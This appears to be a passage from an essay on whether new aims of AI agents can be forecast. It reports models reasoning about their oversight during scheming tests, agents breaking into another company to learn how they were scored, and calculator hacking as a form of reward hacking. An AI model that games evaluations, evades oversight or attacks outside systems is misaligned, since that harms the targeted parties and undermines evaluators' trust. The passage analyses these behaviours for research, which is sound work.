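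Williams and colleagues had measured how often an earlier model, GPT-5.2, reasoned about how people were overseeing it. It did so in 62 to 76 percent of its runs on tests for scheming and for cheating, and in about 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. From figures like these, a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that agents under test would form roughly this kind of aim, an interest in the scoring. But this is a pattern prediction, and it does not indicate that they would attack another company. The simulations of ChatGPT could not have indicated that either, because they covered a single response in an ordinary conversation.

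If the agents wanted a high score, knowing this would have helped a forecaster only as much as knowing that Kasparov wants to win helps a weak chess player.

Interpreting the agents' written reasoning after the attack is easier than forecasting from it, because the reader, like Dray's historian, already knows which act she has to explain. So even if the reasoning pointed clearly to one aim, someone who read it a week earlier might not have predicted the attack.

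The agents also may not have had a new end. If they wanted to understand the scoring because it would help them score well, the break-in was a new strategy for a goal they already had. They would have had a new end if they had come to want that understanding for its own sake. To tell which, we would need to know what they would have done once the knowledge could no longer raise their scores, just as we learn what Schmidtz's runner wants when her knees start to hurt. Even then the end would be new only to the agents, because students have long tried to work out how examiners mark. Calculator hacking also seems to be a new strategy. Williams and colleagues class it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to do well by the measure used to train it.

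None of these studies tests whether anyone can forecast a new end. Binder, Levy and Jones and their colleagues each chose in advance which property of the model's behaviour to predict. Williams and colleagues come closest by searching for unlisted misbehaviour, but they look for new behaviour rather than new purposes.

Such a test is possible in principle. Researchers could start with an agent whose aims they know fairly well and give it enough time and freedom to take up others. Forecasters would record their predictions beforehand, at an agreed level of detail. If the agent took up a new aim, the researchers would arrange things so that pursuing it no longer served the old ones, and see whether the agent carried on. They could also start a hundred copies of the agent from the same point, which nobody can do with the physician. Running a copy would be a good way to forecast the new aim if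 80 of them took up the same one, but if every copy took up a different one, a developer could run any number of them and still not know what the agent she released would come to want.
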